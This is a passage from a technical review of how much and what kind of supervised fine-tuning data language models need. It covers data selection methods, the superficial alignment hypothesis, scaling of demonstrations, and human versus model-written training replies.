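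They used this score to select 10% of each of two model-written datasets, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mitral 7B on the selections. For all four combinations of model and dataset, a judge model preferred the result to a model trained on the full dataset, and the margin of wins over losses was 17% to 31% of the prompts. The models trained on the small sets also scored higher on most benchmarks. Mathematics was an exception with one of the datasets, where Llama scored 52.8% on school maths problems after training on the selected tenth and 55.4% after training on the full dataset.

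Difficult examples were not especially influential. The hardest 10% and the most influential 10% shared only 10% to 14% of their examples, and two unrelated lists would share about 10%. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) likewise found in *Rethinking Data Selection* that choosing difficult examples often works no better than choosing at random.

In October 2026, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four measures that need no elaborate scoring:

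- the total length of an example
- the length of the reply divided by the length of the prompt
- how rare the words in the reply are
- how similar the prompt and reply are in meaning

For each measure, they sorted the examples and split them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens. They then trained a separate model on each group, using two base models and two datasets, for 48 training runs in all.

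The ratio of reply to prompt was the most reliable guide. Models trained on the highest-ratio group consistently had the lowest perplexity on held-out examples. Similarity between prompt and reply also looked useful at times, but mostly because it overlapped with the ratio. In one setting, the group with medium similarity did best, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the high-ratio examples. Removing high-similarity examples hardly affected the results for the ratio.

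The explanation is probably that groups with long replies and short prompts contained more to learn from, because all the groups had equal numbers of tokens and only reply tokens count towards the loss. LIMA does very well by this measure, with replies making up about 90% of its text, compared with about 10% of InstructGPT's.

The models' judged scores overlapped heavily between groups, so the advantage is clear only in perplexity. If perplexity is averaged over all reply tokens, long replies also dominate the test, which would favour models trained on long replies. Necula and colleagues ran each experiment once, on a tenth of the data, and advise against using any one measure as a universal filter.

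### Small sets for reasoning

Two studies from 2025 extended the idea to difficult mathematics, though human annotators contributed much less to the replies. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used existing models to narrow tens of millions of problems down to 817 that were hard to solve, and built worked solutions, starting from official ones where these existed. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME, an American competition for strong school students, against 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose 1,000 of 59,029 questions for quality, difficulty and variety, and had Google's Gemini write the reasoning. A grader judged only 53.6% of these solutions correct, yet the model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the software made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 added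 little, while simpler ways of choosing 1,000, including at random, did about 30 points worse on average. However, a model of the same size trained on 800,000 examples reached 72.6%. Ye and colleagues argue that small sets work because recent base models learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so the examples need only show them how to apply it in long chains of reasoning.

### Does it follow that more good data is useless?

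Many researchers draw a broad lesson from these results. For instance, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, cite LIMA and the filtering studies as evidence that much of a typical dataset teaches a model little or even makes it worse. This is a fair description of Alpaca, but it doesn't establish whether 20,000 good demonstrations would be better than 10,000.

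Removing bad examples and adding good ones change training in different ways. ChatGPT rated fewer than a fifth of Alpaca's examples as good, so a batch of 128 contained about 23 good ones. After filtering, all 128 were good. If Chen and colleagues had then added another 9,000 equally good examples, the batches would have been no cleaner, but the model would have trained on twice as many different tasks. The improvement from filtering therefore doesn't show how much the model would gain from more good examples.

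Two of the experiments varied the number of examples while keeping the standard the same, and they got different results. In LIMA, performance plateaued as the number of Stack Exchange answers grew. Chen and colleagues drew random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 from their 9,229 filtered Alpaca examples. The full 9,229 gave the best model on all four sets of test prompts, and it took about 6,000 to match the original Alpaca model. Variety may explain the difference. Alpaca's tasks range from translation to poetry, so new examples can add new kinds of task, whereas another Stack Exchange answer is usually one more explanation.

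Most of the selection studies also used model-written data, which is full of duplicates and blank replies. In the main test on human-written data, Chen and colleagues kept 2,996 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, and GPT-4 rated the resulting models above those trained on the full set. At 13 billion parameters, the model trained on the filtered set also scored higher on all four benchmarks, including MMLU. So human data can contain enough poor examples to make filtering worthwhile, at least when employees write it in a hurry. But in Shen's 2024 study, training on the 1,000 Dolly examples ChatGPT rated highest gave worse results than training on the full set. Perhaps 1,000 was too few, or the ratings weren't reliable enough for such strict selection.

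Filtering Alpaca cut the cost of training the smaller model from about 27 dollars to 5, which helps a developer who already has the data. But a developer who pays people to write 15,000 demonstrations and keeps 3,000 has still paid for all 15,000. That developer would do better to spend more on instructions and review before the writing starts.

Much also depends on who judges. ChatGPT chose AlpaGasus's data, ChatGPT's ratings trained DEITA's scorers, and GPT-4 judged both sets of models, so a taste that OpenAI's models share could raise a score without making the replies more useful. The human vote for AlpaGasus makes it unlikely that this explains everything. The results for the in-context score are less reassuring. On AlpacaEval, the models trained on the selected tenth beat the full-data models in all four combinations by raw win rate. After the correction for length, they won in only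 two. (One of the two defeats may be a mistake, because the full-data scores printed for Mistral are identical to those for Llama.)

A single round of testing can miss other drawbacks of selecting data. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) argue in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the selection that looks best now can leave a model less able to adapt in later stages of training. Nearly every assistant goes through such stages.

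A direct test of the stronger claim would need a large set of human demonstrations written and reviewed to one standard. Researchers would train models on random samples of increasing size, then measure the models' knowledge, coding and mathematics as well as how much people like their replies. Chen and colleagues' comparison of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 examples has the right design, but a model wrote the replies and the largest sample was small. Meta could have run the test with its 27,540 demonstrations, and may have done so privately.

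## When does more data still help?

More demonstrations keep helping when they train a skill the base model is bad at, such as school maths or coding, but soon stop helping when they only teach a style. In one 2024 experiment, about a hundred examples were enough for a model to learn the formatting, while its reasoning kept improving with thousands. The best-known results in favour of small datasets mostly measured how much people or models liked a reply, which depends heavily on style.

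### What the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts

In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues state the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write many kinds of text, including good answers, and fine-tuning teaches it to choose good answers.

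This has consequences that researchers can test. Suppose a reply succeeds only if both its format and its content are right. Let $f(n)$ be the share of replies in the right format after $n$ demonstrations, and $k$ the share of problems the model can solve. If the two are independent, the success rate is

$$s(n) = f(n)\,k$$

Under the hypothesis, pretraining fixed $k$, and only $f$ depends on $n$. Say the model can solve 40% of the problems ($k$), and 100 demonstrations raise the rate of correct formatting ($f$) from 30% to 95%. The success rate then rises from 12% to 38%, and further demonstrations can add at most 2 points. The model should therefore learn the style early, and its score should flatten once it has. If the score keeps rising after the formatting errors are gone, $k$ must be rising.

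### Formatting settles early, reasoning doesn't

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran this test on base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They trained on sets of growing size, from 100 examples to as many as 10,000, for school maths, questions that take several steps to answer, coding and instruction following. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

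$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ is 8, doubling the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. Each doubling takes twice as many new examples as the one before, so each added example helps less, but accuracy does not plateau. The formula must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The pattern was steadier for maths, coding and multi-step questions than for instruction following.

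To see what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o label the mistakes in Llama 3 8B's wrong answers before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and all of the training examples. Most of the improvement in formatting came with the first 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 in maths). Each correlation uses only four versions of the model, so that difference means very little, and the error counts are better evidence.

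One weakness of the experiment is that every model trained for three epochs, so a set ten times larger also meant ten times as many updates. Kopiczko and colleagues got large gains just from repeating a small set of reasoning examples, so some of the improvement here may also come from the extra updates. A fairer comparison would have held the number of updates fixed.

Another result from the same study fits the hypothesis rather well. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's knowledge cut-off. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After training on multi-step questions that contained none of this news, it answered 32% correctly. The training can't have supplied the facts, so the model had become better at using what it already knew or at guessing.

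### When the wrong answer wins

The same researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task. They scored the answers for correctness and also had GPT-4o pick the better reply, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*:

| Test | Measure | Trained on LIMA's data | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
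| School maths | Preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | Correct | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions | Preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% |

In maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA-trained model, which was right on only 14.7% of the questions. Some of its wins were over answers that were also wrong, but not all. The maths-trained model was right on 46.5% of the questions, and the LIMA-trained model failed to win on only 15.6%, so on at least 30.9% of all questions it won even though its rival was right. Both models could have been right on at most 14.7%, so the judge chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of all questions.

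The accuracy gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because a scoring program that checks for the answer in a set place can miss it in a chatty reply. On the multi-step questions, the more accurate model also had the higher win rate, so win rates aren't always this misleading. But LIMA's plateau was measured using a model's helpfulness grades, so it may be misleading in the same way.

### How short a program is enough?

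A defender of the hypothesis can reply that Llama 3 could already do the maths and needed practice to do it reliably. Whether this is a new capability depends on what "capability" means, and the original wording leaves that unclear. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measurable definition.

They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task. A program that solves 70% of school maths problems from scratch would be enormous, because it would have to handle ordinary English as well as the sums. If it can call on a language model, whose weights $\theta$ don't count towards its length, a short prompt might do. The complexity of task $T$ at score $\delta$, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that gets there:

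$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The hypothesis then says that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest that reached each score. The very short ones contained a compressed prompt with a few worked examples. Medium-length ones contained compressed training data and fine-tuned the model on it each time they ran. The longest contained a set of extra weights.

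Before any adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the score of Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2%. A program 275 times as long, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4%, and even the longest programs hardly improved on that.

They then compared models before and after post-training (all training after pretraining). The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score and 25 million bits to reach its best score for following precise instructions. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, maths scores levelled off only at 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores by almost nothing. On this account, pretraining makes the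 ability reachable, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that both models' post-training had included the training data for both tests. Post-training also raised the best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths for SmolLM3, so it did more than make it easier to reach scores the pretrained model could already achieve, at least with the programs they found.

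Restated this way, the hypothesis is consistent with the power law, because the target score is part of the definition and a higher target may need much more data. The researchers deliberately don't fix how short a program has to be, or how high a score, to count as superficial. The restated hypothesis is a good description of how much a pretrained model already contains, but a developer can no longer use it to decide when to stop buying demonstrations.

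### Apple's small model

Apple's remark that quality outweighs quantity is about its human-written demonstrations. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that small models showed "tremendous improvement" as Apple added prompts, while for larger models, careful work on the data mattered much more than the amount. Apple trained its on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, on more than a million replies.

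Models wrote all of these examples. Apple used a "committee" of its best recent models, trained by different methods. It generated several replies to each prompt from each member, then used a reward model to select the best one. Adding a prompt therefore took some computing time but no annotator time, which makes a million examples practical. Apple doesn't publish the scores behind its claim or say where the gains began to level off.

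Size alone is a poor guide to how much data a model needs. A small model has probably learned less in pretraining, which leaves more for fine-tuning to add. But Raghavendra and colleagues found that within the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the 70-billion-parameter models' accuracy rose faster as the data grew. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Apple's finding. Apple trained its small model to imitate stronger ones over a wide range of prompts, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues trained their models on one task at a time. Apple may also have had less to gain from adding data to its large model, because it had no better model to imitate.

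### FLAN, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

The argument for more data predates LIMA. Google's FLAN collection grew to 1,836 tasks and millions of examples. According to *IKS-Instruct* (Singaravelu, Muruganantham et al., 2026), adding tasks consistently improved results, and the range of instructions mattered as much as the number of examples. Apple cites this work as a reason for scaling up its own SFT data. However, each new task also added examples, so we can't tell from FLAN how much of the improvement came from breadth and how much from volume. Breadth of this kind also wasn't enough to make a good assistant, since a model trained on InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations beat one trained on a million FLAN examples.

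Open recipes have since grown well past LIMA's size. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used 326,000 examples for Tülu 2 and 939,000 for Tülu 3. Alibaba used over 500,000 for Qwen2. These numbers show that developers think larger datasets are worth the expense, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

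Pandia and colleagues provide one. They took 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's data and trained OLMo 2 7B on random samples of them. A random sample has the same average quality as the whole, so only the amount changes:

| Examples | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Python coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60.9 | 47.4 | 30.8 |
| 2,500 | 61.2 | 48.8 | 36.5 |
| 5,000 | 61.6 | 48.5 | 31.1 |
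| 12,500 | 61.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| 50,000 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed after the first 500 examples. Coding gained 15 points, more than half of them between 12,500 and 50,000 examples, so a developer who tracked only knowledge and reasoning would have stopped collecting too soon. The coding scores are noisy, with a dip at 5,000 examples, but the last rise is larger than the other swings.

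The data for Olmo 3, Tülu 3's newer relative, appear in a 2026 comparison of selection methods.

### Two base models, one dataset

How good the base model already is at a task can decide whether more data helps. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, trained two models of similar size, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on two very large datasets. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples, including a lot of maths and code. WildChat has about 440,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT. For each, the researchers compared the full dataset with five random draws of 10,000 examples. These are the scores on school maths, with the five draws averaged:

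| Dataset | Model | Base model | 10,000 examples | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 55.1 | 57.2 | 73.2 |
| OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B | 72.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| WildChat | Llama 3 8B | 55.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| WildChat | Qwen2 7B | 72.4 | 81.8 | 80.8 |

Llama 3 scored 16 points higher in maths when trained on the full OpenHermes set than on 10,000 examples from it. Qwen2, which started out much better at maths, did not improve further beyond the first 10,000. Using the full WildChat set instead of 10,000 examples did not improve either model's maths, presumably because ordinary conversations contain little of it.

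OpenHermes includes MetaMath, a set of problems built by extending this test's training questions. Llama 3's jump may therefore come from learning to solve one style of problem, without becoming much better at mathematics in general. Averaged over all the tests, Llama 3 gained 4 points from the full OpenHermes set, and nearly two-thirds of that came from maths. Qwen2 gained under 2 points on average. Each full-data score comes from a single training run.

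### Selection against random choice

Developers would need fewer examples if they could reliably pick out the most useful ones. Xia and colleagues compared six selection methods with random samples of the same size from the two large datasets, and none was significantly better than random choice. When a method did beat all five random samples, the margin was less than a point.

One training run per method is too few to rule out a modest benefit. Llama 3's average score ranged from 51.6 to 54.0 depending on which 10,000 OpenHermes examples were randomly drawn for training. Comparing a method with only one random draw could therefore show a gain or loss of a point or two by chance.

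Selecting examples can also be slow. One method took about a week to choose 50,000 examples. Researchers gave up on another, which would have needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 high-end processors.

A score that works on Alpaca can fail on a million examples, partly because choosing the same number of examples from a larger pool keeps only the more extreme scores. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 takes the top 5%, while choosing 10,000 from 5.8 million takes the top 0.17%. If the selection rule has a quirk, such as scoring very short prompts too highly, that 0.17% may consist almost entirely of very short prompts.

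Ivison and colleagues measured this by selecting 10,000 examples from pools of both sizes, one target test at a time. These are the average scores of the resulting Llama 2 7B models on seven tests:

| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Most surprising to the model | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 |
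| Similarity to sample questions (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The first two scoring rules did worse than random choice and got worse with the larger pool, but RDS+ improved. It compares the model's internal representation of each candidate with that of a few sample questions from the target test, and takes the closest matches in turn. A larger pool contains better matches. RDS+ also has an advantage over the other rules because it uses sample questions from the test.

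RDS+ also worked when the researchers used it to select a single dataset for all seven tests. Training on the 326,000 examples it selected, about 6% of the pool, gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 50.8 for training on all 5.8 million. Balanced random selection averaged 47.5, so a developer choosing at random could still gain about 3 points by using more data.

RDS+ had a smaller advantage over random choice with Tülu 3's much stronger data and base model, averaging 76.1 against about 74.7. Both beat the official 939,000-example mixture, which averaged 73.3. Tülu 3's developers had goals outside these seven tests, such as safety, so a lower average here doesn't necessarily make the mixture bad. RDS+ looks for data similar to the samples it is given, so its results depend on choosing suitable samples. When the samples were questions from a general chat benchmark, its average fell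 to 67.3, well below random choice.

### Newer tests, and why random choice does well

Work from 2026 mostly supports sceptics of data selection. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) chose sets of 500 to 10,000 examples for particular tasks. Selection usually beat random choice for the smallest sets, but the advantage shrank as the sets grew. In some cases, none of the methods improved on the model without fine-tuning. The most reliable method for Tülu 2's data compares how training on each candidate example would change the model, but on Dolci Instruct, the data that accompany Olmo 3, methods that need less computation did as well or better.

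Pandia and colleagues explain random choice's good results by coverage, meaning how closely a selection keeps the mix of the full dataset. They sorted examples into clusters by their embeddings and compared the share of each cluster in the full data, $P$, with its share in the selection, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

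KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a pool is half maths and half letters, a selection with 55% maths has a divergence of about 0.001, and one with 90% maths about 0.10. Random samples had the lowest divergence in every setting. Models trained on selections with higher divergence tended to do worse, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90, but this doesn't prove that coverage was the cause.

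The researchers then chose one example from each cluster so that every cluster was covered. On three narrow question-answering datasets, this worked no better than random selection, perhaps because random samples already cover a narrow dataset. On Tülu 3, which is broader, covering every cluster reduced the amount of data needed for knowledge questions, but coding still benefited from more examples. A model trained on 2,500 examples chosen this way scored 62.6 on MMLU, slightly above the 62.2 from training on all 50,000. On coding it scored 31.8, below a model trained on a random sample of the same size. Even with 12,500 chosen examples, the coding score was only 40.2, compared with 45.9 for the full dataset.

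The strongest counter-example is *H-MSAE* (2026), which selects training examples using both coverage and quality scores. Models trained on 50,000 examples chosen this way from Tülu 3's 939,000 beat models trained on randomly chosen examples or on the full set at all three scales tested. The advantage over other selection methods was clearer on subjective tests than on objective ones, so taste in replies may account for part of it. Still, the results suggest that many examples in a set of about a million can be unnecessary, and that a selection rule has to preserve the range of tasks when removing them.

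### Spending the same money two ways

Suppose a developer has 50,000 dollars for demonstrations. At 10 dollars each, with a light check, the money buys 5,000. At 50 dollars each, with a thorough expert review, it buys 1,000. If accuracy follows the power law, five times as many examples multiply it by $5^{1/b}$. Let $L$ be the share of that accuracy lost to the extra errors. The larger set is the better purchase when

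$$5^{1/b}\,(1-L) > 1$$

The values below are invented, to show how the decision can go:

| Purpose | Gain from 5 times the data | Loss from extra errors | Result for the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a house style | × 1.00 | 2% | × 0.98 |
| Teach maths to a model weak at it ($b = 8$) | × 1.22 | 10% | × 1.10 |
| Teach medical advice to a strong model ($b = 20$) | × 1.08 | 15% | × 0.92 |

For a house style, 1,000 examples are already plenty, so the set with fewer errors is better. For maths, the larger set is better unless its errors reduce accuracy by more than 18%. For medical advice, the carefully checked set is better, because the model already has most of the knowledge it needs and a lightly checked reply may contain a dangerous dose.

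Later training can affect how much demonstration data is worth buying. If the developer plans reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the two maths sets may lead to similar results, as they did for Misra and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model. It might then be best to buy a few hundred examples and spend the rest of the money on those problems. When Apple was choosing between versions of its SFT models, it had a reward model pick the best of several replies from each version, to see how much reinforcement learning could improve that version.

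How much more data helps also depends on how many skills the dataset covers. For a single narrow task, the benefit shrinks quickly. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained Qwen3 8B to find where two accounts of an event agree or conflict, and a quarter of their 16,916 training pairs gave about 90% of the total gain. A dataset that covers many skills needs enough examples of each. Singaravelu and colleagues, who built a dataset on 41 traditional Indian teaching techniques, found that scores for a technique became stable only with roughly 200 to 500 good examples of it. If about 200 examples per skill are enough elsewhere, 1,000 demonstrations can teach five skills and 5,000 can teach 25.

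In the same project, neither a larger dataset nor a smaller, cleaner one improved the model's score. Two-thirds of the automatically written arithmetic demonstrations contained errors before filtering. Growing the dataset from 13,882 examples to about 20,000, partly with such demonstrations, changed the score from 6.39 to 6.33 out of ten. Cutting it to 7,130 cleaner examples lowered the score to 6.12. The versions also differed in their mix of languages and techniques, so this isn't a controlled test, but here cleaning the data didn't make up for having less of it.

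The developer can also split the same 50,000 dollars between 2,500 lightly checked demonstrations and 500 thoroughly checked ones. It can use light checks for maths and code, where a program can catch many of the mistakes, and expert reviews for medical questions and refusals.

The developer could run a small pilot to measure $b$ instead of using an invented value. Suppose the developer first buys 1,000 lightly checked maths demonstrations, and the model scores 30% after training on 250 of them and 36% after training on all of them. Four times the data multiplied accuracy by 1.2, so $b = \ln 4 / \ln 1.2 \approx 7.6$, and the power law predicts about 44% with 5,000 demonstrations. If the model instead scores 36% both times, the other 4,000 are probably not worth buying.

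## Are demonstrations written by people still better than those written by models?

Demonstrations written by people are probably no longer better for most ordinary requests. A developer can have a model write ten or more replies to a prompt and keep the best, which is often as good a training example as a person would write, for far less money. People still write better demonstrations where models lack the knowledge or where nobody can check the answer automatically, and prompts from real users seem to work better than prompts a model invents. The evidence is weaker than the change in practice suggests, though, because the main studies don't compare a model trained on human replies with one trained on model replies to the same prompts.

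### From writing replies to choosing them

While building Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues at Meta read 180 examples to compare annotators' replies with those of their SFT model. To their surprise, the model's replies were often competitive, so they moved annotators from writing replies to comparing them. They gave no win rate. The model had also learned from the annotators' work, so the check doesn't show that it could have done as well without human demonstrations.

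Meta then had the model produce its own demonstrations by rejection sampling. The model writes $K$ replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one becomes the new training target. Suppose each reply has an independent chance $p$ of being better than an annotator's. The chance that at least one of them is better is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $K = 10$, this is about 89%, so a model whose replies are usually worse than a person's can still supply a better one most of the time.

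The formula assumes that the reward model always finds the best reply, but on Meta's helpfulness data, Llama 2's reward model agreed with people's choices 63% of the time, or 81% when one reply was significantly better. The formula also assumes that the replies are independent, but if the model has learned the wrong date for a battle, all ten may contain it.

Repeated rounds of training on model-written samples can also weaken a skill. The third version of Llama 2's chat model, which Meta trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Touvron and colleagues report that adding the best samples from all previous versions fixed this, but they give no figures.

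By 2024, models were writing most of Meta's fine-tuning data. For Llama 3, Meta typically had a model generate 10 to 30 replies to each prompt from its annotators, then kept the reply with the highest reward score. It added synthetic examples for particular skills, including more than 2.7 million for coding, and only small amounts of human-curated data.

Apple reached a similar conclusion that year. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, replies that its models wrote with guidance from reward models were "on par with, or even superior to, human annotations" in some domains. Apple doesn't name those domains or publish the comparison.

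### Replies that a program can check

Mathematics and code suit this approach best. Apple found that human demonstrations in mathematics were very expensive to collect, because the writers need expert knowledge, and that relying on them alone became impractical as its models improved. Its models instead turn existing problems into new ones, for example by giving the answer and asking for one of the original numbers, and then write several worked solutions to each problem. Apple can filter the solutions using the right answer if it knows it, and otherwise has another model judge them.

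For code, Apple started from 71 programming topics and had a model write interview-style questions, with several solutions and a set of tests for each. Apple then ran the solutions against the tests and kept the solution to each question that passed the most. After a final filter, 12,000 examples remained. Because a model wrote both the solutions and the tests, both could contain the same misreading of a question.

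A developer could run an annotator's code through tests too. The difference is that when a model's solution fails, another attempt costs almost nothing.

Checking matters a great deal when a model learns from its own work. Meta found that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own code did not help, and could even make it worse. Meta then ran the code and returned any error messages to the model for another try, which gave it information it could not have got by imitating itself. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

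Model-written replies are also more consistent. Forty annotators will differ in layout and tone, whereas a developer can give one model a single style instruction, as Meta did in later rounds of Llama 3. But a model also repeats its flaws consistently, and Meta had to remove excess emojis and exclamation marks from its data and cut down on replies that began with an apology.

### Replies that fit the model

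A reply may also work better as a demonstration if the model in training already finds it fairly probable. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested this with a simple rule. They collected several replies to each prompt $x$ and chose the one to which the base model gave the highest probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in R(x)} p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

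Here $R(x)$ is the set of candidate replies and $\theta_0$ is the base model's parameters before fine-tuning. If two solutions to an algebra problem are both correct, but one uses familiar steps and the other uses unusual notation, the rule would normally choose the familiar one.

In their first experiment, several models wrote solutions to about 80,800 maths, coding and logic problems, and the researchers filtered the solutions by their answers. They then fine-tuned four base models on different selections. These are average scores on maths and coding tests:

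| Base model | Replies from the strongest model | Three times as many replies, chosen at random | Best-fitting replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Llama 3.1 405B was the strongest model that wrote replies, but its replies were not the best training data for any of the models trained in this comparison. Tripling the number of replies didn't make up for a poor fit between the replies and the model being trained.

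A second experiment isolates the effect of fit more cleanly. Zhang and colleagues took 350,400 prompts from the data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, each with at least two existing replies. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 after training on the most probable replies, 32.8 on random ones and 30.8 on what appear to be the least probable. (The results table labels the last group "Highest", which looks like a slip.) The order was the same for Mistral and Qwen.

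Under the loss formula, improbable tokens leave the most room for the loss to fall, but a large fall also means a large change to the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small fine-tuning set far from the pretraining text can make a model forget what it knew or pick up accidental patterns.

A closer fit between the demonstrations and the model does not always help, however. When trained on solutions from a fine-tuned copy of the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4, compared with 36.8 on the original dataset, and Mistral 7B averaged 28.4, compared with 32.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a loss of variety, which might also explain Llama 2's trouble with rhymes.

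Models wrote all the competing replies, so these results don't show that human replies fit worse. They may well, because people's phrasing is often less predictable. If so, the rule would tend to reject human replies even when they were more accurate.

### What happens when a model rewrites human text

Some studies start from human writing and measure what a model's editing adds. In *DoG-Instruct*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to pick out the useful parts of documents such as Wikipedia and wikiHow articles, rewrite them as an assistant's reply and add an instruction. Another method keeps the document as the reply and has a model write an instruction that it could answer.

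On AlpacaEval, a Llama 2 7B model trained on the rewritten replies won 53.1% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, compared with 5.9% when it was trained on the documents directly. The rewriting was light, and on average at least 94% of the distinct tokens in a reply also appeared in its document. People supplied nearly all the content, while the model cut text that didn't belong and changed the style.

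The 5.9% probably understates how well unedited text can work. In the same study, a model trained on another dataset built by guessing instructions for documents reached 41.0%. The model trained on the rewritten data also wrote much longer replies than that model, and AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour longer replies.

Rewriting can also do damage. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Selection to Refinement*, compared automatic ways of revising Dolly, the Databricks employees' dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already an assistant, on each version and averaged its scores on seven tests:

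| Version of Dolly | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15,000 | 55.7 |
| DoAug | 15,000 | 46.6 |
| CoachLM | 14,900 | 55.5 |
| WizardLM | 59,000 | 57.8 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 12,000 | 60.4 |

Two of the three older methods produced worse results than the employees' unrevised work. Hu and colleagues argue that rewriting in a single pass often adds noise or changes the meaning. In one example, "My joints ache whenever it is cold" became a complaint about trouble moving the joints.

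Their own method leaves the better examples alone and revises the rest in rounds. In each round, one model finds faults, another rewrites the example, and a third decides whether the new version is better. On Alpaca, three rounds worked best, with an average score of 61.0. Five rounds lowered the average to 57.9, apparently because the examples were edited too much.

Three human evaluators compared 200 of the Dolly examples before and after revision, and a majority preferred the revised version in 166. But revision can make examples less realistic. The method turned "What is the legal drinking age?" into a request for the age in the United States and how it compares with other countries. Few users would type that, and a model also needs practice with vague questions. Nobody revised the same examples by hand, so the study doesn't show whether a human editor would have done better.

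### Human prompts with model replies

Prompts from real users may be worth keeping even when the replies they received are not. For *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took about 454,000 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. They replaced the original replies, which came from 25 models available in 2023, with replies from newer open models.

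Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 out of ten on MT-Bench after training on the best of the old replies, and 6.82 after training on new replies from Llama 3.1 405B. The prompts came from the same users, so most of this gain must have come from better replies.

To test the prompts, Ma and colleagues compared their data with Magpie, a collection in which models wrote the prompts as well as the replies. When the same model wrote the replies for both sets and each had 49,052 examples, training on the human prompts gave a score of 6.20, compared with 5.61 for the model-written ones. With a different model writing the replies and 200,000 examples, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. However, the researchers had chosen the best-rated examples from a pool of about 453,000, so selection may account for some of the difference. With the full datasets, human prompts also did better on two of three other base models.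 On the third, OLMo 2 13B, a version of Magpie that included longer conversations did better.

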